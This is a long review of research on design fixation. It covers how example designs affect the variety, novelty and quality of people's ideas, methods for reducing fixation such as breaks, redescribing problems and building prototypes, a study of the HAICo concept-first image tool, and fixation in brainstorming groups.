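In two experiments with Smith, Ward and Schumacher's toy task, people who had seen example toys borrowed features from them, but their toys were rated more novel than a control group's.

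### How a narrower search can produce rarer ideas

Examples can reduce the variety of a person's ideas and still increase their novelty, because ideas of a single kind are novel if few other people think of that kind.

Suppose a control group produces 100 ideas for carrying a bicycle on a car. Five common kinds, including roof racks, account for 18 ideas each, and inflatable cradles account for 2. A designer who draws one idea of each common kind has a variety of 5 and an average novelty of 1 − 18/100, or 0.82. Another designer sees a picture of an inflatable cradle and draws five versions of it. Her variety is 1, but her average novelty is 1 − 2/100, or 0.98.

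Sio and colleagues suggest that a single uncommon example may encourage people to stop moving between different parts of a problem and search more deeply in one remote area.

The second designer scores so well because the comparison is with people who never saw the cradle. Suppose the researchers show it to a whole group, which produces 60 cradles and 8 ideas of each common kind, and then measure rarity among all 200 ideas. There are now 62 cradles, so a cradle scores only 0.69. Each common kind has 26 ideas and scores 0.87, so the designer who copied the example now gets the lower novelty score. The first comparison suits a company that wants a product unlike those already on sale, while the second is better for a team whose members should produce ideas that differ from each other's.

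### Copying and quality

The link between copying and quality is harder to interpret because it is a correlation. The simplest explanation is that people sensibly reused features that worked. But people who study an example carefully may also be better or more diligent designers. Copying also leaves more time for details, and raters may prefer detailed sketches. Raters may also consider a design more practical if it resembles something that exists.

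A correlation between copying and design quality across studies could come from differences in the examples they used. If people copy more from good examples than from bad ones, studies with good examples will tend to have both more copying and better designs, even if copying more from a given example has no effect on design quality.

Researchers could test whether copying itself helps by telling randomly chosen participants to copy, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did in their bicycle study. Raters would judge the designs without knowing who got which instruction. The result would still depend on the example, since copying a straw that leaks won't improve a cup design. The test also wouldn't show whether the copied design was better than what the same person would have thought of alone, which is the comparison that matters most for fixation.

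### Common and uncommon examples

Chan, Fu and colleagues (2011), in *On the Benefits and Pitfalls of Analogies for Innovative Design*, directly tested how the commonness of examples affects design. They asked 153 students, most of them studying mechanical engineering, to design a cheap, portable device that would collect energy from human motion in poor rural communities. Everyone worked for ten minutes without examples. Most then spent ten minutes looking at two US patents and writing down any ideas they got from them, and designed for another ten minutes. The other 24, the control group, kept working without patents.

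Two engineering academics chose eight patents, two for each combination of commonness and distance from the problem.

| | Students probably knew it | Students probably didn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Generates electricity (near) | Water-wheel generator; recovery of geothermal energy | Ocean-wave generator; freeway power generator |
| Does something else (far) | Mechanism of a pendulum clock; vehicle detector | Accelerometer; earthquake isolation floor |

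Chan and colleagues report effect sizes as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If d is 0.6 and the scores follow a bell curve, about 73 per cent of the higher-scoring group score above the other group's average.

Students who saw common patents had fewer ideas than the control group (d = 0.76) and covered less of the range of possible solutions (d = 1.03). Students who saw uncommon patents did not differ significantly from the control group on either measure. Their ideas were more novel than those of students who saw common patents (d = 0.61), but not significantly more novel than the control group's.

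How common the example patents were made no difference to the average quality of the students' ideas, although Sio and colleagues found that uncommon examples improved quality more than common ones. Each student's ideas varied more in quality after uncommon patents than after common ones or none. Chan and colleagues see this as an advantage because a wider spread makes a very good idea more likely, but the students' best ideas were no better on average.

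The common patents narrowed the search even though students copied no more from them than from the uncommon ones. This fits memory blocking, which can keep a person from thinking of some ideas without making her copy more. The ratio formula also explains why an example's commonness should matter. Suppose a designer could think of four common ideas with a strength of 4 each and four rare ones with a strength of 1 each. The chance that her next idea is a rare one is 4/20, or 20 per cent. An example that adds 3 to the strength of a common idea lowers this chance to 4/23, or 17 per cent. If the example adds 3 to a rare idea instead, the chance rises to 7/23, or 30 per cent.

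Over eight attempts, she would come up with about 4.7 different ideas without an example. The common example would reduce this to 4.5, and the rare one would increase it slightly to 4.8. These differences are much smaller than in the experiment, but the pattern is similar. A common example makes the most likely ideas even more likely, while a rare one raises the chance of an unlikely idea.

Chan and colleagues also found that, across all the students, those who searched more broadly tended to have more novel and better ideas. This fits less well with the view that a deep, narrow search produces novelty. The two findings could both be true, since a broad search gives a person more chances to come across something rare, while an uncommon example takes her straight to it. But the meta-analysis doesn't show that narrowing a search is good in itself.

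### How many examples, and how varied

Everyone who saw patents in this experiment saw two, so it can't show whether fewer would have been better. The evidence for showing fewer examples comes mainly from the meta-analysis, which compares studies that used one example with studies that used several. Those studies may also differ in their problems, participants and time limits, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies only the number of examples.

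Research on idea contests, in which people compete for money, comes closer to such an experiment. Both novices and experts did worse the more competing ideas they saw. However, the competition may have mattered as much as the number of ideas. People who saw earlier ideas as competition felt that the task left them less room, even when many other solutions were still possible. A designer who looks through a catalogue for inspiration has less reason to feel this way.

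Memory blocking predicts that increasing the number of examples does some harm by itself. In the roof-rack example, seeing one of the five ideas reduced the chance of each other idea coming to mind to 12.5 per cent. If the designer had seen three ideas, and each had risen to a strength of 4, the chance for each of the remaining two would have been 1/14, or about 7 per cent.

A large set of examples can also suggest a pattern if the examples are alike. In Smith, Ward and Schumacher's experiment, people repeated the features that the example creatures had in common. People who saw Perttula and Liikkanen's four varied plant-watering devices showed no significant tendency to return to them. This is weak evidence that varied examples cause less conformity, because the tasks were different and the plant-watering experiment was very small.

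More direct tests have had mixed results. Jang (2014) and Siangliulue, Arnold and colleagues (2015) found that the variety of the ideas people were given made no difference to how creative their own ideas were. In the second study, the trend was towards more creative ideas after a less varied set. A varied set might still help people cover more kinds of solution without making any single idea more creative, so researchers need to measure the variety of people's ideas separately from their creativity.

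How examples are presented may matter as much as which ones people see. In one experiment on interface design, people solved a problem better when each example appeared at its place among the possible solutions than when the examples appeared in a list, which doesn't show how far apart the solutions are. The list was also associated with more fixation. People who saw the examples in context tended to use them to work out how the possible solutions were laid out, which helped them decide where to look next.

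### Distance from the problem

Stories about invention often credit ideas from distant fields. The best-known example is probably Velcro, which its inventor based on burdock seeds. Many psychologists have argued that distant sources are the most likely to lead to creative breakthroughs, because they share a useful structure with the problem but look nothing like it.

The patent experiment partly supports this. Students who saw patents for something other than generating electricity had more novel ideas than those who saw generators (d = 0.56), although neither group differed significantly from the control group. They also had about one idea fewer on average. That difference disappeared in the last ten minutes, after the students had finished studying the patents, so it probably arose because it takes time to see how a device such as a clock mechanism might help collect energy. Distance didn't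 affect the average quality of their ideas or the quality of their best one.

Some of the extra novelty may have come directly from the patents. Students used features of distant patents more often than features of near ones (d = 0.60). Chan and colleagues measured novelty against the ideas students had before they saw any patents, so an unusual feature copied from a patent counted as novel, as a copied cradle does in the first calculation above.

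Students used the features of the near patents no more often after seeing them than before. This is surprising because seeing a device that solves the same problem causes fixation in most experiments. The students may have avoided fixation because they had already worked for ten minutes and had ideas of their own to build on.

Only patents that were both distant and uncommon led to more novel ideas than seeing no patents (d = 1.14 for average novelty). This is a large effect, but it rests on two patents, one for an accelerometer and one for an earthquake isolation floor. Both devices respond to movement, so they may have been unusually helpful for the task of collecting energy from movement. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that odd examples could have affected their results.

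A larger study of real projects came to nearly the opposite conclusion. Chan, Dow and Schunn (2014), in *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources*, examined 707 proposals on OpenIDEO, a website where people work together on social and environmental problems. Contributors first post "inspirations", such as existing solutions to similar problems, then post their own proposals and cite the inspirations they used. An expert panel shortlists the most promising proposals, considering both novelty and usefulness, and it shortlisted 16 per cent of those in the study.

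The researchers used a computer model to measure how far each source was from the problem. The model sorted the words in all the documents into 400 topics and compared the mix of topics in each source with the mix in the problem description. For a project on electronic waste, a recycling scheme would be near the problem and a text on why people value their possessions would be far from it. The model's scores agreed with the average human rating about as well as the two most similar raters agreed with each other.

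Proposals with more distant sources were less likely to make the shortlist. When the average distance of a proposal's sources increased by one standard deviation, its odds fell by about a third. A proposal with a 16 per cent chance would drop to about 11 per cent. The true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 51 per cent. But the pattern was almost identical across all twelve design challenges, so it doesn't seem to depend on one unusual problem. Proposals with very distant sources did about as well as proposals that cited no sources at all.

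These contributors had weeks to develop their proposals, so a lack of time can't easily explain why distant sources did badly. But they chose their own sources, so other explanations remain. For example, someone who knows a field well may both cite sources from within it and write better proposals. The study also covers only sources that people chose to cite, so it leaves out the unnoticed influences typical of fixation.

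The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. In the patent experiment, distant examples increased novelty but not average quality. The OpenIDEO panel wanted both novelty and usefulness, and a distant source could easily lead to an original proposal that wouldn't work. Distant examples might therefore be better for finding an unusual starting point, and near ones for producing a workable proposal. The right choice can also depend on what the design is for. In one experiment on product styling, designers who saw similar products that expressed the intended character made designs that were about as original as those of designers who saw no examples, and more coherent in character.

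This explanation doesn't resolve every conflict. Wilson and colleagues (2010) found that distant examples led to no more novelty than near ones, though near examples reduced variety and distant ones did not. Fu, Chan and colleagues (2013), in *The Meaning of “Near” and “Far”*, found lower novelty and quality with distant examples and argued that a moderate distance works best. If so, studies could disagree because their "distant" examples were moderately distant in some cases and too remote to help in others. Chance may also explain some of the disagreement. Of the earlier experiments that Chan, Dow and Schunn reviewed, only four had at least 18 people in each condition, and those four were evenly divided over whether distant sources help.

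### Inside and outside the usual range

In *The Impact of Examples on Creative Design*, Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues (2011) proposed classifying examples by whether they resemble what people would have thought of anyway. Neither an example's distance from the problem nor how likely people are to have met it before measures this directly. Restrictive examples lie within the usual range of solutions to a problem and should cause fixation, while examples from outside that range should stimulate people to think of other solutions. They based the distinction on C-K theory, which describes design as movement between what designers know and ideas that they can't yet call true or false. They were partly motivated by brain-imaging research in which examples did not always cause fixation and could even stimulate creativity.

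This helps explain why the same procedure can produce opposite results. A roof rack is a common way to carry a bicycle, so a drawing of one reinforces a solution that many designers would have considered first. An inflatable cradle is unusual and may lead a designer to consider soft or temporary supports for the first time. The results on commonness fit this explanation, as does Perttula and Liikkanen's finding that examples built on common ideas led to the most repetition.

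Researchers have to decide whether an example is restrictive before they see its effects. If they call it restrictive because people fixated on it, no result could contradict the theory. A simple way to classify an example is to check how often a control group produces the same solution without help. The solution is inside the usual range if many members produce it and outside if hardly anyone does.

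In the Sydney experiments, however, pictures of unfamiliar designs often had no effect. An unfamiliar example can stimulate a designer only if she understands it well enough to use it. This might be another reason why moderately distant examples sometimes work better than very distant ones.

### Pictures, words and prototypes

Purcell and Gero's early experiment and the Chicago experiments on uses for a tyre both suggest that pictures are more likely than words to cause fixation, perhaps because pictures contain more detail.

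By contrast, Chan and colleagues found that students who read written summaries of patents used more of the patents' features (d = 0.60) and had about two fewer ideas than those who saw drawings. The medium made no significant difference to the novelty or range of solutions, or to how much their quality varied.

The materials probably account for much of this conflict. A photograph of a tyre swing can be understood at a glance, and its description takes two words. A patent drawing may be hard to decipher without an explanation, while a patent summary explains how the device works but takes time to read. When the researchers counted only the final ten minutes, the students who had read a summary no longer had significantly fewer ideas.

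McKoy and colleagues (2001) found that novice designers' ideas were, on average, more novel and of higher quality after they saw sketches of example designs than after they read descriptions of them. These studies don't support a general rule about whether pictures or words work better. The medium may matter less than how easily people can understand an example and how much irrelevant detail the example contains.

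Christensen and Schunn (2007) found that having detailed prototypes around tended to limit the distant analogies that engineering designers recalled. A finished-looking model's shape, colour and material can remind a designer of similar objects, even though few of these details matter to the principle behind the model. This finding is about what designers recalled, so it does not show that prototypes made their final designs worse.

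### When people see the example

In most fixation experiments, people see the example before they have had any ideas of their own. Search for Ideas in Associative Memory, a theory of how people generate ideas, may explain why this timing matters. In this theory, a person retrieves a familiar concept, such as a hotel, and uses its features to think of ideas. When those ideas run out, she has to find another concept. An example can help her find one, but if she sees it while she is still having ideas, it may interrupt her and make her lose the ones she was about to reach.

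Tseng and colleagues (2008) found that distant examples had more effect on people who had already started working on the problem. Among these people, those who saw distant examples produced more distinct ideas than those who saw near examples or none, though distant and near examples led to similarly novel ideas. Distant examples may have more effect at this stage because people keep an unsolved problem in mind and become better at noticing anything that might help with it.

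*Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work* (Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer, 2014) describes an experiment first published in 2012. The researchers asked 81 people to draw animals for an Earth-like planet and showed them examples early, late or repeatedly. Early or repeated examples led to more creative drawings than late ones.

The two experiments used different kinds of example, which could explain the conflict. An animal from the same planet is easy to use from the start, while a distant analogy may make little sense until a person has struggled with the problem. A late example also has less time to influence what people draw, so it will affect the average less if researchers count every drawing from the session. The meta-analysis has not settled the question, though later researchers cite it in favour of showing examples before people start.

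Neither experiment let people decide when they needed help. Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues (2015), in *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, gave people 15 minutes to think of products made from an imaginary fabric that could display images and video. One group could ask for three new examples at any time. Another received them after 30 seconds without typing, a third received them every three minutes, and a fourth saw none. Other online workers rated the ideas for novelty and value.

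| When three new examples appeared | Average number of ideas | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|
| On request | 10.9 | 0.18 |
| After 30 seconds without typing | 13.8 | −0.01 |
| Every three minutes | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| Never | 10.9 | −0.18 |

The ideas of people who asked for examples were more novel than those of people who received examples when idle and people who saw none, but not significantly more novel than those of people who received examples every three minutes. The value of the ideas did not differ significantly between the groups. The number of ideas differed significantly only between people who received examples when idle and people who received them every three minutes. Siangliulue and colleagues also conclude that examples at regular intervals led to fewer ideas than no examples, but that difference was not significant.

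Most of the people who could request examples said they did so when they ran out of ideas. On average, they waited 31 seconds after their last idea, almost exactly the delay the researchers had chosen for the idle group. Timing alone therefore doesn't explain why requested examples led to more novelty. Siangliulue and colleagues suggest that people may need to realise they are stuck before an example can help. An example shown to someone who has stopped typing may interrupt her while she is still thinking.

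The researchers' exclusions make this result less certain. They dropped 7 of the 26 people in the request group because they had asked for examples only once or not at all. The remaining 19 may have been more interested in the task or in the examples, and the other groups had no similar exclusion. A fairer test would keep everyone assigned to each group.

When people had an idea just after seeing examples, it included features borrowed from them in 84 per cent of cases in the request group and 53 per cent in the idle group. Only 4 of the 145 ideas were identical or nearly identical to an example. Copying more features went with more novelty, as it did for the distant patents.

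The researchers also distinguished abstract from superficial borrowing. One participant saw an idea for stuffed animals whose faces change when someone hugs them, and suggested road flags that change colour to warn of danger. The two ideas share only the principle of a display that responds to its surroundings. Another participant saw clothes that detect stress from the wearer's heart rate, and suggested clothes with beating organs on the outside, which share only a subject with the original. Superficial borrowing was more common in both groups.

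This fits the bicycle experiments, in which encouragement made students copy visible parts but not the principle of modularity. It suggests that people might copy less from an example, and take something different from it, if it described only the principle. To test this, researchers would have to show the same solution at several levels of detail in the same medium, so that differences between words and drawings didn't affect the results.

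### The evidence by property

Few of these findings have been closely replicated. *Inspiration and fixation*, a review of 25 experiments with a similar approach, counted 14 properties that researchers had varied and found that both methods and results differed widely. The table therefore gives the likely direction of each effect and notes where results conflict.

| Property | Variety | Novelty | Quality | Strength of evidence |
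|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any example, compared with none | Lower | Higher | Better when people copy more | Fairly strong for variety and novelty; the link between copying and quality is a correlation |
| Fewer examples | Unclear | Higher | Higher | Moderate; rests mainly on the meta-analysis |
| Uncommon rather than common | Higher | Higher | Conflict: better in the meta-analysis, no change on average in the patent experiment | Moderate for variety and novelty |
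| A varied set | Possibly higher | Unclear | No clear effect on creativity | Weak and mixed |
| Distant rather than near | Conflict: higher in Wilson's experiment, no change with patents | Conflict: higher with patents, no change in Wilson's and Tseng's experiments, lower in Fu's | Conflict: no change with patents, lower in Fu's experiment, fewer shortlisted on OpenIDEO | Several studies, with no agreement |
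| Outside the usual range | Unclear | Probably higher | Unclear | Indirect; based on results for commonness |
| Pictures rather than words | No clear effect | Conflict: higher with sketches, lower with tyre photographs, no change with patents | Higher with sketches | Mixed; depends on the materials |
| Principle rather than details | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Very weak; no direct test |
| Early rather than late | Lower with distant examples | Unclear | More creative drawings of animals | Conflicting, with different kinds of example |
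| On request rather than when idle | Unclear | Higher | No change in value | Weak; one experiment with uneven exclusions |

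## What reduces fixation

A designer who chooses her examples carefully still remembers the products she already knows, so researchers have tried other kinds of defixation, meaning any instruction, material or procedure intended to reduce fixation. The simplest is a verbal warning, which works best when it names specific features. Other methods are meant to change what a designer recalls, how she describes the problem, how she tests her ideas, or how aware she is of her own habits.

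### Taking a break

If an example blocks other ideas because it comes to mind easily, a designer should do better once the example has faded from memory. Researchers test this by having people work on a problem, do something unrelated, and then return to the problem. Psychologists call the benefit of such a break incubation.

The ratio formula for memory blocking shows how a break could help. In the earlier example, suppose the roof rack's strength falls from 4 to 2 during a break, while the four other ideas stay at 1. The chance that the roof rack comes to mind next drops from 50 to 33 per cent (2/6), and the chance of each other idea rises from 12.5 to 17 per cent. The designer then wastes fewer attempts on the roof rack, even though she has learned nothing new.

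In *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined over a hundred studies and found that breaks help on average, especially on tasks with many possible answers, where the effect was larger than for word and picture puzzles. People benefited more if they had worked on the problem for longer beforehand, and less if they spent the break on something demanding.

In an experiment on design, however, a short break halfway through the sketching session did not reduce fixation as the researchers had expected. Two groups of industrial design students worked on the same problem, one after seeing a picture of a solution and the other after reading a description of it, and both showed fixation. The break may have been too short for the example to fade from memory. The students had also been sketching before the break, so they may have returned to their own drawings of much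 the same solution.

A break is also unlikely to help when the blocking idea comes from long experience. In Wiley's word puzzles, it didn't help people who knew a lot about baseball. A designer who takes a break should at least put the example and her sketches out of sight. She might also resume work in a different room, because a new context helped people with Smith and Beda's word problems.

### Describing the problem differently

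Some briefs name part of the solution. A designer asked for a bicycle rack will probably think of racks, but she could instead list the jobs to be done, which are holding a bicycle still while a car moves, keeping it off the paintwork and letting one person load it. Engineers call this list a functional description. They then look for several ways to do each job and combine these into complete designs.

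Analogies can suggest ways to perform each function of a design. In the WordTree method, which Linsey, Markman and Wood described in 2012, designers take the verb for an important function and look up more general and more specific verbs. Someone designing a peanut sheller might go from "shell" to "remove a covering", and from there to "peel", "husk" and "scale". Each verb points to a field where people have already solved a similar problem.

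Linsey and colleagues gave engineering academics a sheet of aids that combined functions and analogies with other hints. Even if the sheet had clearly reduced fixation, the experiment could not have shown which part was responsible. A method that leads designers to distant fields also gives them distant examples, which have had mixed results.

McCaffrey (2012), in *Innovation Relies on the Obscure*, proposed the generic-parts technique, a way to describe objects without implying their usual uses. A person lists an object's parts and asks whether each one can be broken down further and whether its description implies a use. If it does, she replaces the description with one based on shape or material. A candle, for example, consists of wax and a wick. "Wick" implies burning, so she calls it a string, and then a bundle of long fibres.

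This matters in a puzzle where people have to fasten two heavy steel rings together with little more than a candle and a match. Melted wax isn't strong enough, but the wick can tie the rings together. People McCaffrey trained in the technique solved 67 per cent more problems of this kind than a control group. That figure is relative, so if the control group had solved three problems out of eight, the trained group would have solved about five.

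The technique targets functional fixedness, so it is of little use when a brief includes no object to take apart. It should be more useful for redesigning an existing product, or for seeing more in an example than a finished solution.

### AI tools that put concepts before pictures

People who ask a chatbot for a poster usually get a finished picture at once, and may then spend their time correcting it when another concept would have been better. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (Wen, Phung and colleagues, 2025) presents HAICo, an image tool that separates exploring from refining. Users first see a grid of cards, each with a title, a thumbnail and a short description of a concept. They can edit these cards, add their own or ask for more. The tool makes a full image only after they pick a card.

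When the user wants to change the image, HAICo turns her request into a set of choices. In one example, the poster showed a cow interrupting students on their phones, and the tool offered to make the cow a friendly mascot, a playful coach or a tour guide. She can go back to the concepts at any time without losing her work.

Wen and colleagues asked 24 people without formal training in art or design to make posters on themes such as spending less time on phones. Each person used HAICo for one poster task and ChatGPT for another. They explored an average of 2.88 concepts with HAICo and 2.04 with ChatGPT. Raters scored the HAICo posters higher for novelty (3.22 against 2.41 out of 5), and the posters each person made with HAICo differed more from one another. The two tools did not differ significantly in how useful the posters were or in how many people considered ready to print.

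HAICo clearly led to more novel posters, but this is weaker evidence that it reduced fixation. The tool supplied many of the ideas, and two participants felt they were mostly choosing and guiding ideas that weren't theirs. Nobody measured whether people copied features from the cards or from the first image. Four of the five raters had also taken part in the study, although they didn't know which tool had produced each poster.

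The comparison covers two whole systems, so it can't show how much of the difference came from seeing concepts first. The researchers tested one component separately. Using the participants' opening requests, they asked the same language model for ideas, either with an instruction to connect the task with distant fields such as mythology or internet culture, or with a plain request for creative and diverse ideas. The instruction to connect distant fields produced more diverse ideas. Anyone can give an ordinary chatbot such an instruction. A few participants who used HAICo first later asked ChatGPT for ideas before asking it for a picture.

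### Building and testing

Building a cup and filling it with water reveals a leak that a drawing wouldn't. But a physical model takes work, and people are reluctant to abandon something they have worked on. Economists call effort or money already spent a sunk cost.

*Physical Models and Design Cognition* (Viswanathan and Linsey, 2011) summarises an experiment in which people had three hours to design objects that would hold papers together, using only steel wire. One group sketched their ideas, another also built them, and a third built and tested them. A fourth group sketched, knowing they would have to build their ideas later. When people built their ideas, a larger share of the ideas met all the requirements. This makes sense because it's hard to tell from a drawing whether a bent wire will grip. Novelty and variety did not differ significantly between the groups.

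Building therefore helped people notice what didn't work, but there was no sign that it widened or narrowed their search. The wire was cheap and quick to bend. To test whether a larger investment would matter, Viswanathan and Linsey (2013) ran a second experiment in *Role of Sunk Cost in Engineering Idea Generation*. It added a condition in which models took much longer to build, according to a summary of the research grant in the database Grantome. Some people worked in steel and others in plastic.

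In his doctoral dissertation, *Cognitive Effects of Physical Models in Engineering Idea Generation*, Cherickal Viswanathan (2012) reports that the clips people built in plastic as they went along were significantly less varied than those in the other conditions. He thinks people who spend longer building their first ideas become more attached to variations of those ideas, and he concludes that physical models don't cause fixation in themselves.

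The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Plastic differs from wire in more than building time, and a slow build leaves less time for other ideas even if the designer isn't attached to the first one. The experiment partly controlled for the material, because other participants sketched first and knew they would build in plastic. A stricter test would give everyone the same material and the same number of attempts, and vary only the work each model required.

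When designers start from a faulty example, building can help them recognise the fault. Youmans (2011), in *The Effects of Physical Prototyping and Group Work on the Reduction of Design Fixation*, found that people who could work with physical materials as they designed fixated less. In the three-week student project that compared familiar and unfamiliar features, Viswanathan and Linsey found that building and testing helped students understand the disadvantages of what they had copied and significantly reduced their fixation.

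The dissertation describes a similar pattern with model stunt cars. Students who had seen a flawed example copied its LEGO blocks in their first designs and relied on them somewhat less in their final ones. The same students made both sets of designs, so extra time and practice may explain part of the improvement. Cherickal Viswanathan also cautions that the benefit may depend on a designer's experience with open-ended problems.

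A model made on a computer may not have the same benefit. In one classroom experiment, first-year students used computer-aided design software to develop their ideas. They copied features from an example they had seen, and copied more when the example was more detailed. The software showed them what a design looked like, but didn't immediately show whether it would work.

Viswanathan and Linsey also looked at what student teams changed when they built models for industry-sponsored projects. One of the researchers judged that 25 of the 29 changes improved the design, a count that leaves out three ideas teams abandoned after building them. In ten award-winning products described in books, the researchers found that 34 of 35 changes were improvements, but such books mostly report changes that succeeded. The designers of these products often added features while prototyping and very rarely removed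 any. A team can improve a concept a great deal in this way without asking whether it was the right one.

Having to build a design may affect a project from the start. In *Analysing influences on design space exploration*, Yamashita, Zorn and colleagues (2025) followed eight master's students in Magdeburg, Germany, who designed a Bluetooth speaker and had to hand in a full-scale paper model for a grade. The researchers concluded that this requirement limited how widely the students explored, but all the students had to build a model, so there was no comparison group. In the wire experiment, expecting to build did not significantly reduce novelty or variety. A graded model due at the end of a semester may put more pressure on people to choose something safe than the wire task did.

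Building a model is most likely to expose a flaw when the model can visibly fail at the thing the example got wrong. A paper cup can do this in a few seconds if it is filled with water, but not if it is left empty. Designers are more likely to become committed to a design when its model is slow or expensive to make and is the only one they have. Viswanathan and Linsey recommend materials that take little time, money and effort early in a project. Making several rough models before improving any of them should also help, because the designer can then compare them.

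### Seeing your own fixation

Most people can accept that designers get fixated and still assume that they themselves don't. In research on advertising, people learned to resist deceptive adverts only after seeing proof that one had fooled them. In Neroni and Crilly's letter-maze experiment, a lecture on fixation made no significant difference. Drawing on the advertising research, they also gave one group proof of their own fixation.

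The 36 people in the proof group first solved five water-jar problems that all needed the same long method. That method also worked for a sixth problem, but adding the contents of two jars was quicker. The researchers asked for the simplest solution each time. They then asked participants to look back at their answer to the sixth problem and say whether they had noticed the shorter method. All but three had become fixated. Those who had missed the shorter method read that this was probably a fixation effect, and everyone got an explanation with examples from daily life.

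All the groups then did the same letter mazes. The seventh maze was the first with a shorter path, and the eighth could be solved only by that path.

| Result | Shown their own fixation | Read a lecture | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Used the long path in the seventh maze | 72% | 94% | 92% |
| Solved the eighth maze | 33% | 26% | 18% |
| Average time of those who solved it | 10.9 seconds | 29.6 seconds | 29.4 seconds |

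The groups differed significantly in the seventh maze (p = 0.01). Showing people their own fixation led roughly one more person in five to avoid the long path, but nearly three-quarters still used it. The differences in success rates in the eighth maze were promising but not significant (p = 0.44). Among those who solved it, people who had seen their own fixation were faster, though this compares only 12 people with 9 and 7.

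Neroni and Crilly recruited 168 people online and removed 59 of them, more than a third, because they hadn't completed the activities properly. If the kinds of people removed differed across the three versions of the first session, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

The proof group also had more relevant practice. They had looked for simple solutions themselves, and most had then learned that they had missed one. The others had read about the jars or calculated volumes with a given formula. The benefit may have come from learning to check for a shorter method after several similar problems, whether or not people felt personally vulnerable. To separate these explanations, researchers could give another group the same jar problems and show them the shorter method without mentioning fixation.

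Neither task involved design, and a designer who suspects she is fixated has no shortest path to look for. The second task also came immediately after the first, and the researchers don't know how long the effect lasts. They suggest that people might need a demonstration at the start of every session.

The professional designers Crilly interviewed in 2015 had come to a similar view from experience. They thought the most effective protection was to reflect on their own past episodes of fixation. This may be a better form of the same treatment, since the examples come from the designer's own work, but nobody has tested it against a control group in design.

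### A plan for one session

Suppose a designer has two hours to come up with a disposable coffee cup that won't spill when someone knocks it over. People must be able to use it with one hand, and it can't have a straw. Her client has sent a photograph of a cup with a lid and a leaking straw.

| Minutes | What she does | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Solves six water-jar problems and checks whether she missed a shorter method | One experiment, with puzzles only |
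| 10–25 | Writes down her own ideas before looking at the photograph | Mostly practice; the patent experiment offers indirect support |
| 25–40 | Lists the cup's jobs and finds an analogy for each | An experiment with engineering academics; no significant benefit |
| 40–50 | Looks at the photograph, renames the parts without their uses, and lists features to avoid | Experiments, though the one on renaming parts used puzzles |
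| 50–65 | Puts everything away, leaves the room and does something undemanding | Many experiments on other problems; no benefit in the design experiment |
| 65–80 | Adds new ideas, and looks at one uncommon example if she runs out | Experiments for uncommon examples; weaker evidence for waiting until she is stuck |
| 80–110 | Builds and tests three rough cups of different kinds | Experiments for finding flaws; the number of cups is practice |
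| 110–120 | Checks the designs against her list and chooses one to develop | Experiments for naming features; the final choice is practice |

Her list of jobs might include holding the coffee, letting the drinker get it out and keeping it in when the cup falls over. For the last job, she might think of a sauce bottle that opens only when someone squeezes it, or a toy that rights itself because its base is heavy. She can redescribe the lid in the photograph as a thin disc with a raised edge. A disc could also go halfway down the cup, where it would slow the liquid if the cup tipped. She writes "straw" on the list of features to avoid. She also writes "anything that stays open when nobody is drinking", because an abstract feature is easy to overlook.

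She then uses paper cups, tape and plastic film to make one cup with a slit that opens under pressure, one with a weighted base and one with an inner disc. She spends about ten minutes on each, then fills it with water and knocks it over. If the slit leaks, she notes this and moves on, repairing nothing until she has tested all three. This rule also comes from practice, but it follows from the evidence on sunk cost, since an hour spent perfecting the slit would make it harder to give up.

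Nobody has tested the whole sequence. A fair test would give a control group the same two hours to use as they liked, because several of these steps take time that could be spent generating ideas. If the designer had only one hour, she should drop the jar problems first and the water test last.

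## How ideas converge in groups and across users of one AI system

In a group, every idea a member shares becomes an example for everyone else. If one of four people designing a coffee cup starts by suggesting a snap-on lid, the other three hear that idea before they have had many of their own. The first ideas in a meeting tend to be common ones, and common examples narrowed the search most in the patent experiment, so the first ideas a group hears may restrict its search most.

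### Four people in a chat window

In *Collaborative Fixation* (2011), Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith tested whether people in groups fixate on each other's ideas. Fradera (2011), in *Stuck on your ideas*, describes their three experiments. In the first, undergraduates spent twenty minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. Half of them worked in groups of four and could read the other members' ideas in a chat window. The rest worked alone, and the researchers pooled their lists afterwards to form "nominal groups". The pooled lists contained more ideas and covered more categories than the lists from the chat groups.

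Pooling makes the comparison fair, because four people usually have more ideas than one whether or not they talk. But the result doesn't show that reading other people's ideas caused the difference. The chat groups also had to split their time between reading and writing, and some members may have worried about what the others would think.

In the second experiment, each participant had a single partner, who was secretly working for the researchers. The partner posted between one and twenty typical ideas from the categories that had been most popular in the first experiment, such as transport and food. Participants who saw many of these ideas came up with ideas that were less novel and covered fewer categories, and they rarely reached the uncommon categories that the partner had left out. The number of ideas they had didn't change significantly, because they had more ideas in each category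 they did consider. We would expect this from memory blocking if each idea about buses brings more ideas about transport to mind.

Everyone in this experiment had a partner, so simply having one can't explain why some participants covered fewer categories than others. Seeing more of a partner's ideas reduced the variety of participants' ideas but not the number, which suggests that fixation wasn't the main reason the chat groups in the first experiment had fewer ideas.

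In the third experiment, the partner's typical ideas appeared only in the first half of the session. People who then spent five minutes on an unrelated task had 86 per cent more ideas in the second half than people who worked straight through, and covered 57 per cent more categories. The break made no difference to people who had not seen the partner's ideas, which suggests that the benefit did not come from rest. People also tend to have fewer ideas after the first few minutes, so a few extra ideas late in the session could produce a large percentage increase. Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, describes the findings on breaks as mixed.

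### Waiting, worrying and making less effort

According to *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, four people brainstorming aloud also tend to produce only about half as many ideas as four people working alone. The main cause, according to *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (2014), is production blocking, or having to take turns to speak. Kohn and Smith's participants could type whenever they liked, so waiting to speak can't account for their results.

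People also put in less effort when their contribution seems unlikely to matter, which psychologists call social loafing or free riding. This should mostly reduce the number of ideas, so it poorly explains why participants had as many ideas as usual but in fewer categories.

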